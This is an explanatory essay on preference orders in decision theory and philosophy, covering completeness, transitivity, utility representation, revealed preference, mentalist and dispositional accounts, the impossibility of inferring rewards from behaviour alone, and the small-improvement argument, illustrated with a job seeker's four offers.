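# Whether humans and machines have well-defined preferences

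## What a preference order is

A preference is a comparison that ranks one outcome above another. Decision theory and much of economics start from the preferences of agents, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, most often people. Both fields usually assume that an agent's preferences fit together into one consistent ranking, called a preference order. This is a strong assumption. Philosophers have doubted that even an ideally rational person must satisfy it, psychologists have tested it on ordinary people, and researchers now test it on machines.

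The machines in question are mostly language models. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far, and writes by picking one piece after another. Its developers then train it further on feedback about its answers, so that answers like the highly rated ones become more probable. When a user asks which of two outcomes it prefers, it will usually name one. A small amount of mathematics, which applies to both people and machines, defines exactly what it means for such answers to form an order.

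### Preferring, liking, wanting and choosing

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four senses of "preference" in everyday English. A speaker may mean enjoyment (the dog prefers ground beef to dry food), a judgement that one thing is better than another (a politician prefers one policy), favouring (a hiring rule gives one group a better chance), or a bare choice (the soup, not the salad). He argues that economists mostly use, and should use, a demanding version of the second sense, which he calls a total comparative evaluation. This is a ranking in light of everything the agent thinks relevant. His later chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Bonnie, who would have more fun with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. Most people would say she prefers to go out, but an economist would say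 she prefers to stay in, since her promise counts towards the ranking along with the fun.

Wanting differs from preferring because a person can want a thing without comparing it to anything else. Freese (2008) points out in *Preferences* that a person can desire both of two things, or neither, and still prefer one. For example, a patient who dreads both surgery and radiotherapy can still prefer one of them.

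Choosing is an action, but people have preferences about many things they never act on. Hausman's example is a man who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Some economists still define preference as a pattern of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgement that explains choices.

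The items in a preference order have to be outcomes, described fully enough to include whatever matters to the agent. Hausman, for example, has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", because his choice would depend on whether he is at breakfast or has just mowed the lawn on a hot afternoon.

### Four job offers

The formal treatment needs only one relation, weak preference. A ≽ B means that the agent holds A to be at least as good as B. For any two options, there are four possibilities. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If only B ≽ A holds, the agent strictly prefers B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent and ranks the two exactly level, written A ~ B. If neither holds, the agent has a preference gap, which means it does not rank A above, below, or level with B.

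Suppose that Ines has four job offers. Two are from an accountancy firm, for the same work at the same pay, at a north branch and a south branch equally far from her home. The third is a position in a provincial orchestra, and the fourth is a night shift in a warehouse. She prefers each of the other offers to the warehouse job, and she considers the two branches equally good. She has no ranking between accountancy, which pays well, and the orchestra, which is the work she trained for. She doesn't think that either is better, or that they are equally good.

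Her preferences can be drawn as a diagram with the warehouse in a box at the bottom. Lines run up from it to two other boxes, one on the left containing both branches and one on the right containing the orchestra. No line connects these two upper boxes. An upward path from one offer to another means that she strictly prefers the higher one, a shared box means a tie, and two boxes with no upward path between them indicate a gap. Of the six pairs of offers, three are strict preferences, one is a tie and two are gaps.

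A tie and a gap may feel alike to Ines, since she has no favourite in either case, but improving one option slightly can show which it is. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* calls a version of an option a "sweetening" if it is just like the original except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about. Suppose the north branch adds £500 a year. Ines now prefers it to the south branch, because any improvement that she notices and cares about breaks a tie. The same £500 may not make her prefer the north branch to the orchestra. If she had been indifferent between those two, the raise would have made her prefer the north branch, because "sweetened north ≻ north" and "north ~ orchestra" together imply "sweetened north ≻ orchestra". So if the raise leaves her as undecided as before, she was never indifferent between them.

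### The properties of a ranking

That last inference relied on transitivity, one of four properties that serve to classify rankings.

Reflexivity means that every option is at least as good as itself. Nobody disputes it.

Completeness means that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B, B ≽ A, or both. It allows ties but not gaps, so Ines's ranking is incomplete. Textbooks often introduce preferences in a way that assumes completeness. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Preferences and utility*, describe a person's preferences as answers to a questionnaire that offers three replies for each pair: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. Ines could not give any of these replies about the orchestra.

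Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Ines's ranking is transitive. When ≽ is transitive, strict preference and indifference are too, so if A is level with B and B with C, then A is level with C. The lack of a ranking is not transitive. Ines does not rank the sweetened north offer against the orchestra, or the orchestra against the original north offer, but she ranks the sweetened offer above the original.

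Antisymmetry means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ A, then A and B are the same option, so two different options cannot tie. Ines's ranking is not antisymmetric, because the two branches tie but are different jobs.

Mathematicians have names for the combinations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard ones. Four of them matter most for preferences:

| Name | Properties of ≽ | Ties between different options | Gaps |
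|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | reflexive, transitive | allowed | allowed |
| Partial order | reflexive, transitive, antisymmetric | excluded | allowed |
| Total preorder, or weak order | reflexive, transitive, complete | allowed | excluded |
| Linear order | all four | excluded | excluded |

A transitive ranking with both ties and gaps is called a preorder. Writers who want to allow for gaps often call preferences a "partial order", but strictly, a partial order has no ties, and real preferences have many (few people care which of two identical tins they take from the shelf). In the diagram, the boxes form a partial order because tied jobs share a box, while the jobs themselves form only a preorder.

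Strict preference, ≻, is a strict partial order whenever ≽ is transitive, because ≻ is then transitive too and no option is better than itself. But ≻ carries less information than ≽. Someone who knew only Ines's strict preferences among the four offers would know that she prefers three of them to the warehouse. They could not tell that she is indifferent between the two branches and has no ranking of the orchestra against either.

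### Numbers for a ranking

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory states the basic theorem that a ranking of finitely many options has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive.

A ranking that matches a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. Conversely, any complete and transitive ranking can be matched by scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower. If A ≽ B fails, then B ≻ A by completeness. B's count then includes everything in A's count, plus B itself, which A's count lacks, so B scores higher.

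Ines currently has no utility function, because any number for the orchestra would put it above, below or level with the branches, and she has not ranked them in any of these ways. She could adopt any of the three rankings without breaking transitivity. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that incomplete preferences could be completed without violating the other requirements. If Ines comes to prefer the orchestra to the branches, counting gives the warehouse 1, each branch 3 and the orchestra 4. The numbers 0, 10 and 11 would work equally well, because only their order matters.

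Incomplete preferences do have a weaker numerical representation, in which A ≻ B guarantees u(A) > u(B) but not the reverse. The scores 1, 3, 3 and 4 represent Ines's original, undecided preferences in this way. But anyone who inferred her ranking from those scores would wrongly conclude that she had a preference for the orchestra.

Without the word "finitely", the theorem would be false. Hausman describes a buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, her ranking is complete and transitive but has no utility function. Each level of efficiency would need its own interval of the number line, and the line cannot hold that many separate intervals.

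Utility in this sense marks an option's place in a person's ranking, although the word once meant something close to pleasure. Nineteenth-century economists largely held that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and they derived preferences from its quantity. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. Economists have since started with the ranking and assigned numbers to match it. Hausman compares the numbers to row numbers on lined paper where a person has listed her options, with the better ones higher up. Saying that she took the banana because it had more utility than the apple only means that she preferred it.

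Row numbers record only the order of the options, so their averages can't be used to rank gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of options scored 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of options scored 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the options the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem by having the agent rank lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They added two axioms to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B in a lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes the lottery worse. An agent's preferences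 satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u represents them as maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Only the zero point and the unit of u are then arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. We can set the warehouse at 0 and the orchestra, now Ines's favourite, at 1. If she is indifferent between a branch job and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the orchestra and a one-quarter chance of the warehouse, the branch job has a utility of 3/4. The numbers now measure how far apart her options are. The theorem implies only that her preferences match the result of such a calculation, not that she calculates anything.

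### Three ways to lack an order

Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted "for the moment" the picture of an individual with complete preferences, who has "a clear intuition of preference" between any two events (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*). An agent's preferences can fail to form a complete and transitive order in three ways.

The agent may leave some pairs unranked, as Ines did with the orchestra and the branches.

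The rankings may also run in a circle. Ines might compare each pair of offers by whichever difference strikes her most. She prefers the north branch to the orchestra because it pays more, the orchestra to the warehouse because she likes the work more, and the warehouse to the north branch because a night shift leaves her days free. She ranks every pair, but no utility function can represent her rankings, because the number assigned to the north branch would have to be larger than itself.

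A person may also have no settled ranking, because her answer changes with how the question is worded. Ines might name the orchestra when a friend asks which job she would take, and the accountancy firm when the friend asks what salary would make the two equal. It is then unclear which preference relation is hers, and until that is settled we can't ask whether the relation is complete or transitive. Economists usually assume that this problem doesn't arise, without listing the assumption among their axioms. Hausman counts independence of context and framing among these implicit assumptions, and considers it "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

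Some would treat shifting answers as a kind of gap. Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an attraction that lasts over a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes of context. By that definition, an agent whose answer flips with the wording of the question has no preference about that pair, and the ranking is incomplete. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a person who reports every time that she cannot rank two jobs is in a different state from one who confidently ranks them in opposite ways on two occasions. A forced choice, a test in which the subject must pick one of the options shown, can hide this difference. If Ines had to pick, she might tick the orchestra on Monday and accountancy on Tuesday, and her answers would look just like those of someone who changes her mind.

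Whether preferences are circular or shift also depends on what counts as the same option. Hausman gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If we treat "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as different outcomes, Jack's preferences can be ranked from best to worst. With enough redescription, nobody's preferences ever violate transitivity, and nobody's answers ever shift, because each new wording makes a new option. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This prevents arbitrary redescription, but it requires a prior view about which differences are worth caring about, which the formal definitions do not supply.

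## Whether preferences are patterns of choice or states of mind

A ranking is a mathematical object, and philosophers and economists disagree about what it describes about a person. Behaviourists hold that Ines's preference for the orchestra over the warehouse is a pattern in what she chooses, or would choose. Mentalists hold that it is a state of mind that helps cause her choices, and that an observer can be wrong about it. The answer affects which agents can have preferences and how much anyone can learn about those preferences by watching how they behave.

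### Samuelson's axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand from choices alone, without mentioning utility. He needed only one restriction, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, as Guala (2019) reports in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, a shopper who chooses one batch of goods over a second cannot choose the second over the first.

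Suppose coffee costs £1 a packet and tea £2, and Ines spends £10 on two packets of coffee and four of tea. A week later coffee costs £2 and tea £1, and she spends £10 on four packets of coffee and two of tea. The second basket would have cost her £8 in the first week, so she passed it over when she could afford it. The first basket would have cost £8 in the second week, and she passed that over too. Her purchases reveal a preference for each basket over the other, which violates the axiom.

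The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version for choices from any menu, which allows an agent to find several options acceptable. If X is acceptable on one menu that includes Y, then whenever a menu includes both and Y is acceptable, X must be acceptable too.

An observer who knew what Ines would accept from every possible menu could use this axiom to build a preference order. Let X ≽ Y mean that she accepts X from some menu containing Y. The relation is complete, because she must accept something from each two-item menu. To see that it is transitive, suppose X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, and offer her all three. If she accepts Z, the axiom requires her to accept Y as well, and if she accepts Y, it requires her to accept X. So she accepts X in every case, which means X ≽ Z.

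Completeness here follows simply from the rule that Ines must accept something. She has no ranking between the orchestra and the accountancy firm, but this method can't show that a ranking is missing. It yields a tie if she finds both jobs acceptable, or a strict preference if the observer sees only the contract she signs.

### The wrong bottle

Ines wants wine with dinner. She leaves the wine on the shelf and takes a bottle of vinegar, which she thinks is wine. Nobody would conclude that she prefers vinegar. We can infer her preference from her choice only if we also know what she thought was in the bottles.

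Guala makes the same point with two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better, so the two men make the same choice with opposite preferences. A behaviourist could ask what each man believes, but belief is the kind of hidden mental state that behaviourists meant to avoid. Nor can the behaviourist infer the beliefs from behaviour without first knowing the preferences.

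*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts part of this criticism but argues that it does little damage to the theory. According to the paper, revealed preference theorists must take some facts about the mind into account, but only when they describe the options. They should model Tony as choosing from a menu without Vesuvio on it, and his preference can then still be a pattern of choice.

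Daniel Hausman replies in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) that, on Thoma's proposal, Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and nobody could tell this by watching them walk into the restaurant. He also doubts that a theorist can find out what Tony believes without assuming what Tony wants. Thoma could answer that economists may take information about people's beliefs from other sources and need no theory of how to discover them. That seems reasonable for economics, but it gives up the original hope of inferring preferences from behaviour alone.

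### The case for mental states

Hausman's main argument is that people have preferences among outcomes they cannot choose between. A voter chooses how to vote but not who wins, and her preference about who wins explains her vote. In a game where one player moves first, that player needs preferences among outcomes that only the second player can select. If preferences were patterns in the first player's own choices, she would have none among those outcomes, and game theorists could not write down her payoffs.

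A behaviourist can appeal to hypothetical choices and say that the voter would choose this winner if the decision were hers. Hausman answers that this attributes to her a present disposition to choose in a certain way if she came to believe something, and that such a disposition is already a mental preference.

Another worry is that if "Ines prefers the orchestra" only means that she picks it, her preference can't explain why she picks it. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) distinguishes two readings of the claim that actions reveal preferences. When a man joins a riot against the government, the claim could mean only that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism. It could also mean that he wants a new government, which may be false, because he may have joined only because staying on the sidelines looked dangerous. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed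 preferences*, replies that the objection relies on the wrong theory of explanation. On the unificationist view she recommends, a theory can explain by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns, even if it doesn't identify causes. This reply works better when there are many choices to explain, such as a lifetime of purchases, than when there is only one, such as joining a riot.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism by comparing economics with other sciences. They criticize the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics" in which only choices count as evidence and two theories that predict the same choices have the same content. Dietrich and List think this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the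 people who used them. Physicists accept electrons because the best theory of what they do observe requires them. Dietrich and List also see no reason to fix the evidence in advance, since economists could use verbal reports or brain measurements as well as choices.

The comparison with electrons shows that preferences could be real even if they cannot be observed directly. We have to judge case by case whether they are real, by checking whether theories that posit them do better than rival theories. Dietrich and List regard talk of minds as a higher level of description that physiology does not replace, and they do not think preferences are brain processes.

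### Committees and crabs

Guala rejects both positions and thinks preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt. Calling salt soluble means that it dissolves in water, which we can know without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, saying that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza describes what he will do in given circumstances, which include his beliefs, but leaves open what goes on inside him.

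Different mechanisms may underlie the same preference. In Guala's example, Tony fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The first time someone offered it to him again, his stomach turned. The second time, he felt nothing but remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. Guala thinks it is correct to attribute one preference to Tony throughout, although three different mechanisms produced his refusals. Philosophers call such a property multiply realisable.

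Some of the mechanisms are not psychological. Guala imagines a buyer who compares cars two at a time and always chooses the one that is better on more of three features: comfort, speed and price. For some sets of cars, she will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A university hiring committee that votes by majority on pairs of candidates can produce the same cycle, even if every member has a consistent ranking. Presenting the cars differently might remove the buyer's cycle, but the university would have to change its voting rules to remove the committee's.

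Guala extends the point to animals. When laboratory mice must work for different kinds of water, they respond to changes in the work required along a regular demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks give up a poor shell more readily than a good one. Researchers can vary the work or the shocks to find the point at which the animal switches, and Guala counts this as evidence of genuine preferences.

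This position is closer to Dietrich and List's than it may seem. They are functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays, and they take the role of a preference to be motivating action. Both sides therefore separate preferences from choices and allow the underlying mechanisms to differ. They disagree mostly about whether to call preferences mental. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, goes further and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of preference.

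Hausman has since accepted that Guala's wider notion can apply to committees, animals and robots, and that his own mental account covers only humans. So showing that a machine has no mind would not be enough to show that it has no preferences. To have preferences in Guala's sense, the machine would still need dispositions stable enough to support predictions, and something that functions as belief. Which machines meet those conditions depends on what an attitude is, which is disputed.

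### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple. When one apple remains in the basket, she takes nothing, out of politeness. When two remain, she takes one. If her options are described only as taking an apple or taking nothing, she prefers taking nothing in the first case and taking an apple in the second, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

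There is obviously nothing wrong with her. She cares about manners as well as fruit, so we need to describe her options more fully, as "taking an apple and leaving one", "taking nothing" and "taking the last apple". If she ranks them in that order, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, both choices give her the best option available. We can also predict from this description that she will leave the last pear.

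Another of the encyclopedia's cases looks similar but has a different explanation. A visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves. He has learned something about his friend from the new offer, and this has changed his belief about what staying for tea would involve.

Redescribing the options could make any behaviour seem consistent, as it did with Jack's circular preferences. If the guest took apples on some evenings and refused them on others, regardless of how many remained, an observer could treat each evening's options as new outcomes, and her choices could then never violate the axiom.

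The extreme case uses functions over histories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. For any agent, we can define a function that gives a history one point for each step at which the agent does what it would in fact do in that situation, and no points for other steps. The agent's actual behaviour gets the highest possible score, so the agent maximises this function. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point about artificial agents. A robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function that rewards twitching at every step. We therefore learn nothing about what a machine will do from the fact that it maximises some function over histories. The claim becomes informative only when we restrict the function, for example by letting it depend only on the state of the world that the machine brings about.

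Broome's limit on redescription gives sensible results here. A person can reasonably care whether she takes the last apple, but not what date she takes it, unless the date affects something else that matters. However, an observer could not learn from any record of her choices which differences are reasonable to care about.

In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma instead recommends describing options at whatever level of detail best captures the person's choices in the setting under study. If someone drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before a stressful meeting, the options need to mention the meeting. Thoma sees no guarantee that descriptions detailed enough to make choices consistent will match anything the person has an attitude about, since people mostly evaluate particular features of an option rather than the whole bundle. Hausman accepts the mismatch but regards it as ordinary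 idealisation. Either approach will do for an economist predicting tea sales, but both require judgement about how finely to divide the options, because any choices can be made consistent by describing the options in enough detail.

### One act, opposite goals

Even with the options fixed and the beliefs known, an observer still has to work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it, because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

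They describe an agent with three objects. A policy, π, gives the action the agent takes in each situation. A reward function, R, assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, laziness and bias. A planner and reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π. The observer is assumed to know π perfectly, so watching the agent for longer would add no information.

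The first result is that every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, a planner p that ignores its input and always outputs π satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is short because nothing yet limits what a planner can be.

Suppose Ines has two contracts on her desk, one from the orchestra and one from the warehouse, and she signs the orchestra's. At least three pairs fit:

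| Reward for orchestra | Reward for warehouse | Planner | What she signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | orchestra |
| −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | orchestra |
| 0 | 0 | signs with the orchestra regardless | orchestra |

In the first row, she is rational and gets what she wants. In the second, she is perfectly anti-rational, so she prefers the warehouse but always picks the option she likes less. In the third, she wants nothing in particular. More contracts wouldn't help, because in every situation, reversing the sign of all the rewards and also reversing the planner leaves her action unchanged.

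The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists routinely discard contrived hypotheses even when they fit the data, and anti-rationality sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument has three steps.

First, no planner-reward pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy and takes only a few extra lines of code.

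Second, the three kinds of pair in the table are almost as simple as that minimum. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines define a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and a few more define the planner that takes the highest reward. The reversed pair and the indifferent pair are just as easy to build. Similarly, the exact opposite of the correct account of a person is about as simple as the correct account, since it needs only two added minus signs.

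Third, the correct account is probably much more complex than the minimum, because it would have to state how biased the person is, and when. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include such details. It also has to say which of her habits count as errors, and cultures and even single individuals disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann give arguments for this conjecture but no proof.

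The second step assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. This condition is needed because the length of a program depends on the language, and someone could devise a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program. The requirement is mild, and a language that broke it to favour the right answer would have that answer built in.

The result matters most to someone who wants to act on Ines's behalf. A strict behaviourist can say that the three rows describe the same preference because they predict the same choices, but a friend deciding whether to help her get out of the orchestra contract can't treat them as the same. A machine that must serve an unknown reward function has no safe compromise either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes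 its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

An assumption about the planner, the reward or both restores identification. Samuelson's approach assumes that people choose what they rank highest. This fixes the planner and leaves only the first row of the table, though the size of its numbers can still vary. A weaker assumption, noisy rationality, makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Ines would sign with the orchestra three times out of four, its value exceeds the warehouse's by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Noisy rationality rules out the anti-rational reading because it assumes that better options are more likely to be chosen. But it treats every error as random, so a man who means to leave work at six and always stays until eight will appear to prefer leaving at eight.

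Other researchers add specific biases to their models, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future, and estimate them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call all such additions normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which goals are likely, and can't be learned from observation. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

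Functionalists have a reason to accept at least one of them. If the function of a preference is to move an agent towards the option it ranks higher, then a state that always moved Ines towards the lower-ranked option would not be a preference for the higher-ranked one. This rules out the second row, but it doesn't settle which of her ordinary lapses are mistakes and which show what she wants. Asking her would help only if the observer also assumed that she answers sincerely, because answering is also an action, and an anti-rational Ines would get that wrong too.

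## Whether some options are unranked

Ines had no ranking between the orchestra and the accountancy firm, and she still had none when the firm offered an extra £500 a year. Many philosophers and economists think that careful people who know all the relevant facts can have gaps like this. Others think that people would give the same answers if they had a ranking that was hidden or blurred. Since the 1980s, economists have run experiments in which people can decline to rank two options, and a sizeable share do.

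### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. The small-improvement argument builds on cases like this one. Put in terms of preferences, it has three premises:

1. She prefers neither the legal career nor the musical one.
2. She prefers a slightly better-paid legal career to the original legal career.
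3. She does not prefer the better-paid legal career to the musical one.

If the two original careers were level, the better-paid legal career would rank above the musical one, as with Ines's £500 raise. It does not (premise 3), so the original careers were not level. She prefers neither of them (premise 1), so she has no ranking between them.

The raise must be large enough for her to care about but too small to settle the choice of career. A penny would probably fail premise 2, and a tenfold increase in salary would probably fail premise 3. The argument needs only one amount that satisfies both premises.

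According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Both wrote about preferences. In the 1980s Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the argument to value, asking whether one career really is better than the other. The versions about preference and value need separate defences, because a person might rank two careers whose values cannot be compared, or fail to rank two whose values can.

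In Parfit's example, the First Poet and the Novelist are candidates for a literary prize, and neither is worse than the other. A Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal", which does not mean that they are tied.

### Ignorance and vagueness

A walker who sees two distant hills may be unable to say which is higher. If someone adds a stone to the top of one, she still can't say, yet both hills have definite heights. Perhaps the would-be lawyer is similarly unsure of her own preferences. Premises 1 and 3 would then show only that she doesn't know her ranking, though she might still have one. Donald Regan defends a similar view about value. He argues that for any two items described fully enough, either one is better or they are precisely equal, so judgements of incomparability are mistaken.

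The walker could measure the hills. The would-be lawyer can also find out more about the hours, the colleagues and the pay, which may settle the matter, but she may learn all of it and remain undecided. Anyone who still thinks she has a ranking then has to explain what it consists of. If preferences are dispositions, as Guala holds, a hidden ranking should produce steady choices across different days and different wordings of the question, and without them there is little reason to believe it exists. If preferences are mental states that only sometimes reach awareness, a hidden ranking is harder to rule out.

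John Broome thinks that cases like Raz's are cases of vagueness. He fixes the musical career and lines up legal careers from worst to best. The musical career is better than the worst legal career and worse than the best. If exactly one legal career in between is neither better nor worse than the musical one, Broome counts the two as equally good. If there are several, it may be false that either career is better, as Raz believes. Or it may be neither true nor false, just as it is neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

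Broome supports the second possibility with his collapsing principle. For "better", it says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose that for a range of salaries it is plainly false that law is better and plainly false that music is better. Because "better" is vague, this range should have a blurred upper edge, where it is still false that music is better, and no longer false, though not yet true, that law is better. But the principle implies that law is better at that salary, so the edge can't be blurred. Broome concludes that no such range exists, and that all the legal careers in the middle are borderline cases.

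The collapsing principle has trouble with other comparisons. Suppose Ann's only friend is borderline bald, and Bea's friends all have thick hair. It is false that Bea has more bald friends than Ann, but it is not false that Ann has more bald friends than Bea. The principle then implies that Ann has more bald friends, so her friend must be bald, which contradicts the assumption that he is a borderline case. Philosophers have published many counterexamples to the principle, though some still defend versions of it.

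The vagueness reading doesn't depend on Broome's principle. Evaluative words are vague anyway, so if vagueness can explain the career case, we don't need a more mysterious failure of comparison. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Ruth Chang, who believes that some options are neither better, worse nor equal, grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. But she argues separately that borderline cases can be settled by decree. Once we stipulate that a man with thinning hair counts as bald, nothing about his hair remains to be discovered, but if the would-be lawyer stipulates that law is better, how the careers compare is still an open question. This reply relies on intuition about the case, and Broome, who holds that vagueness can be wide and important, could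 say that the question feels open only because so much depends on it.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepts the conclusion that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. He also argues for incomparability without relying on small improvements. Many people would be indignant if they were offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more, because anyone who took the money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That is a problem for a theory of value, but much less of one for a theory of preference, because people's preferences may well depend on their conventions.

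Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, objects that the argument tacitly assumes that better, worse and equally good are the only ways two things can compare. She argues that there is a fourth, which she calls being "on a par". Even if the argument shows that none of the first three relations holds between two options, they may be on a par rather than incomparable.

Chang's main example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. Chang then assumes that a small difference in a single respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that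 Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

*Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that the argument may beg the question. Someone who believes in incomparability already thinks that it begins somewhere along the series, so the assumption rules out their view from the start.

Parity matters less for preference orders than for value. If the would-be lawyer neither prefers one career nor ranks them equally, she has a preference gap, whether or not the careers are on a par. Two options can also be on a par without anyone having a gap in their preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other, so one person could firmly prefer law and another music without either making a mistake.

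### Several scales at once

Ines's incomplete ranking had no utility function, but several functions together can represent a ranking like hers. Call the original legal career A, the musical career B and the better-paid legal career A+. Suppose the would-be lawyer scores all three on two scales, each of which is a complete way of evaluating a career:

| Career | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
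| A, law | 3 | 1 |
| B, music | 1 | 3 |
| A+, better-paid law | 3.1 | 1.1 |

She ranks one career above another only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. A and B are therefore unranked, because A scores higher on the first scale and B on the second. A+ ranks above A because it scores higher on both. But A+ and B are still unranked, because A+ scores 3.1 to B's 1 on the first scale and 1.1 to B's 3 on the second. These rankings satisfy all three premises of the small-improvement argument.

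This rule always satisfies transitivity. If one career scores at least as high as a second on every scale, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first scores at least as high as the third on every scale. Two careers tie only if their scores are equal on every scale, so a raise breaks the tie if it increases one career's score on any scale and lowers none of its others.

The size of a gap depends on how much the scales disagree. Suppose she gives the first scale a weight w between 0 and 1, gives the second 1 − w, and adds the weighted scores. A then scores 1 + 2w and B scores 3 − 2w, so A beats B when w is above 0.5. A+ scores 1.1 + 2w and beats B when w is above 0.475. If she finds every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, and ranks one career above another only when it scores higher at all of those weights, then A and B are unranked and the raise doesn't change that. If she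 accepts only weights from 0.48 to 0.6, A and B are still unranked, but the raise puts law ahead.

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed his approach in 2004. Their model uses a set of utility functions, and one lottery is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. With only one function in the set, this is ordinary expected utility theory. Truman Bewley proposed a related model with one utility function and several probability distributions, for people who are unsure how likely events are.

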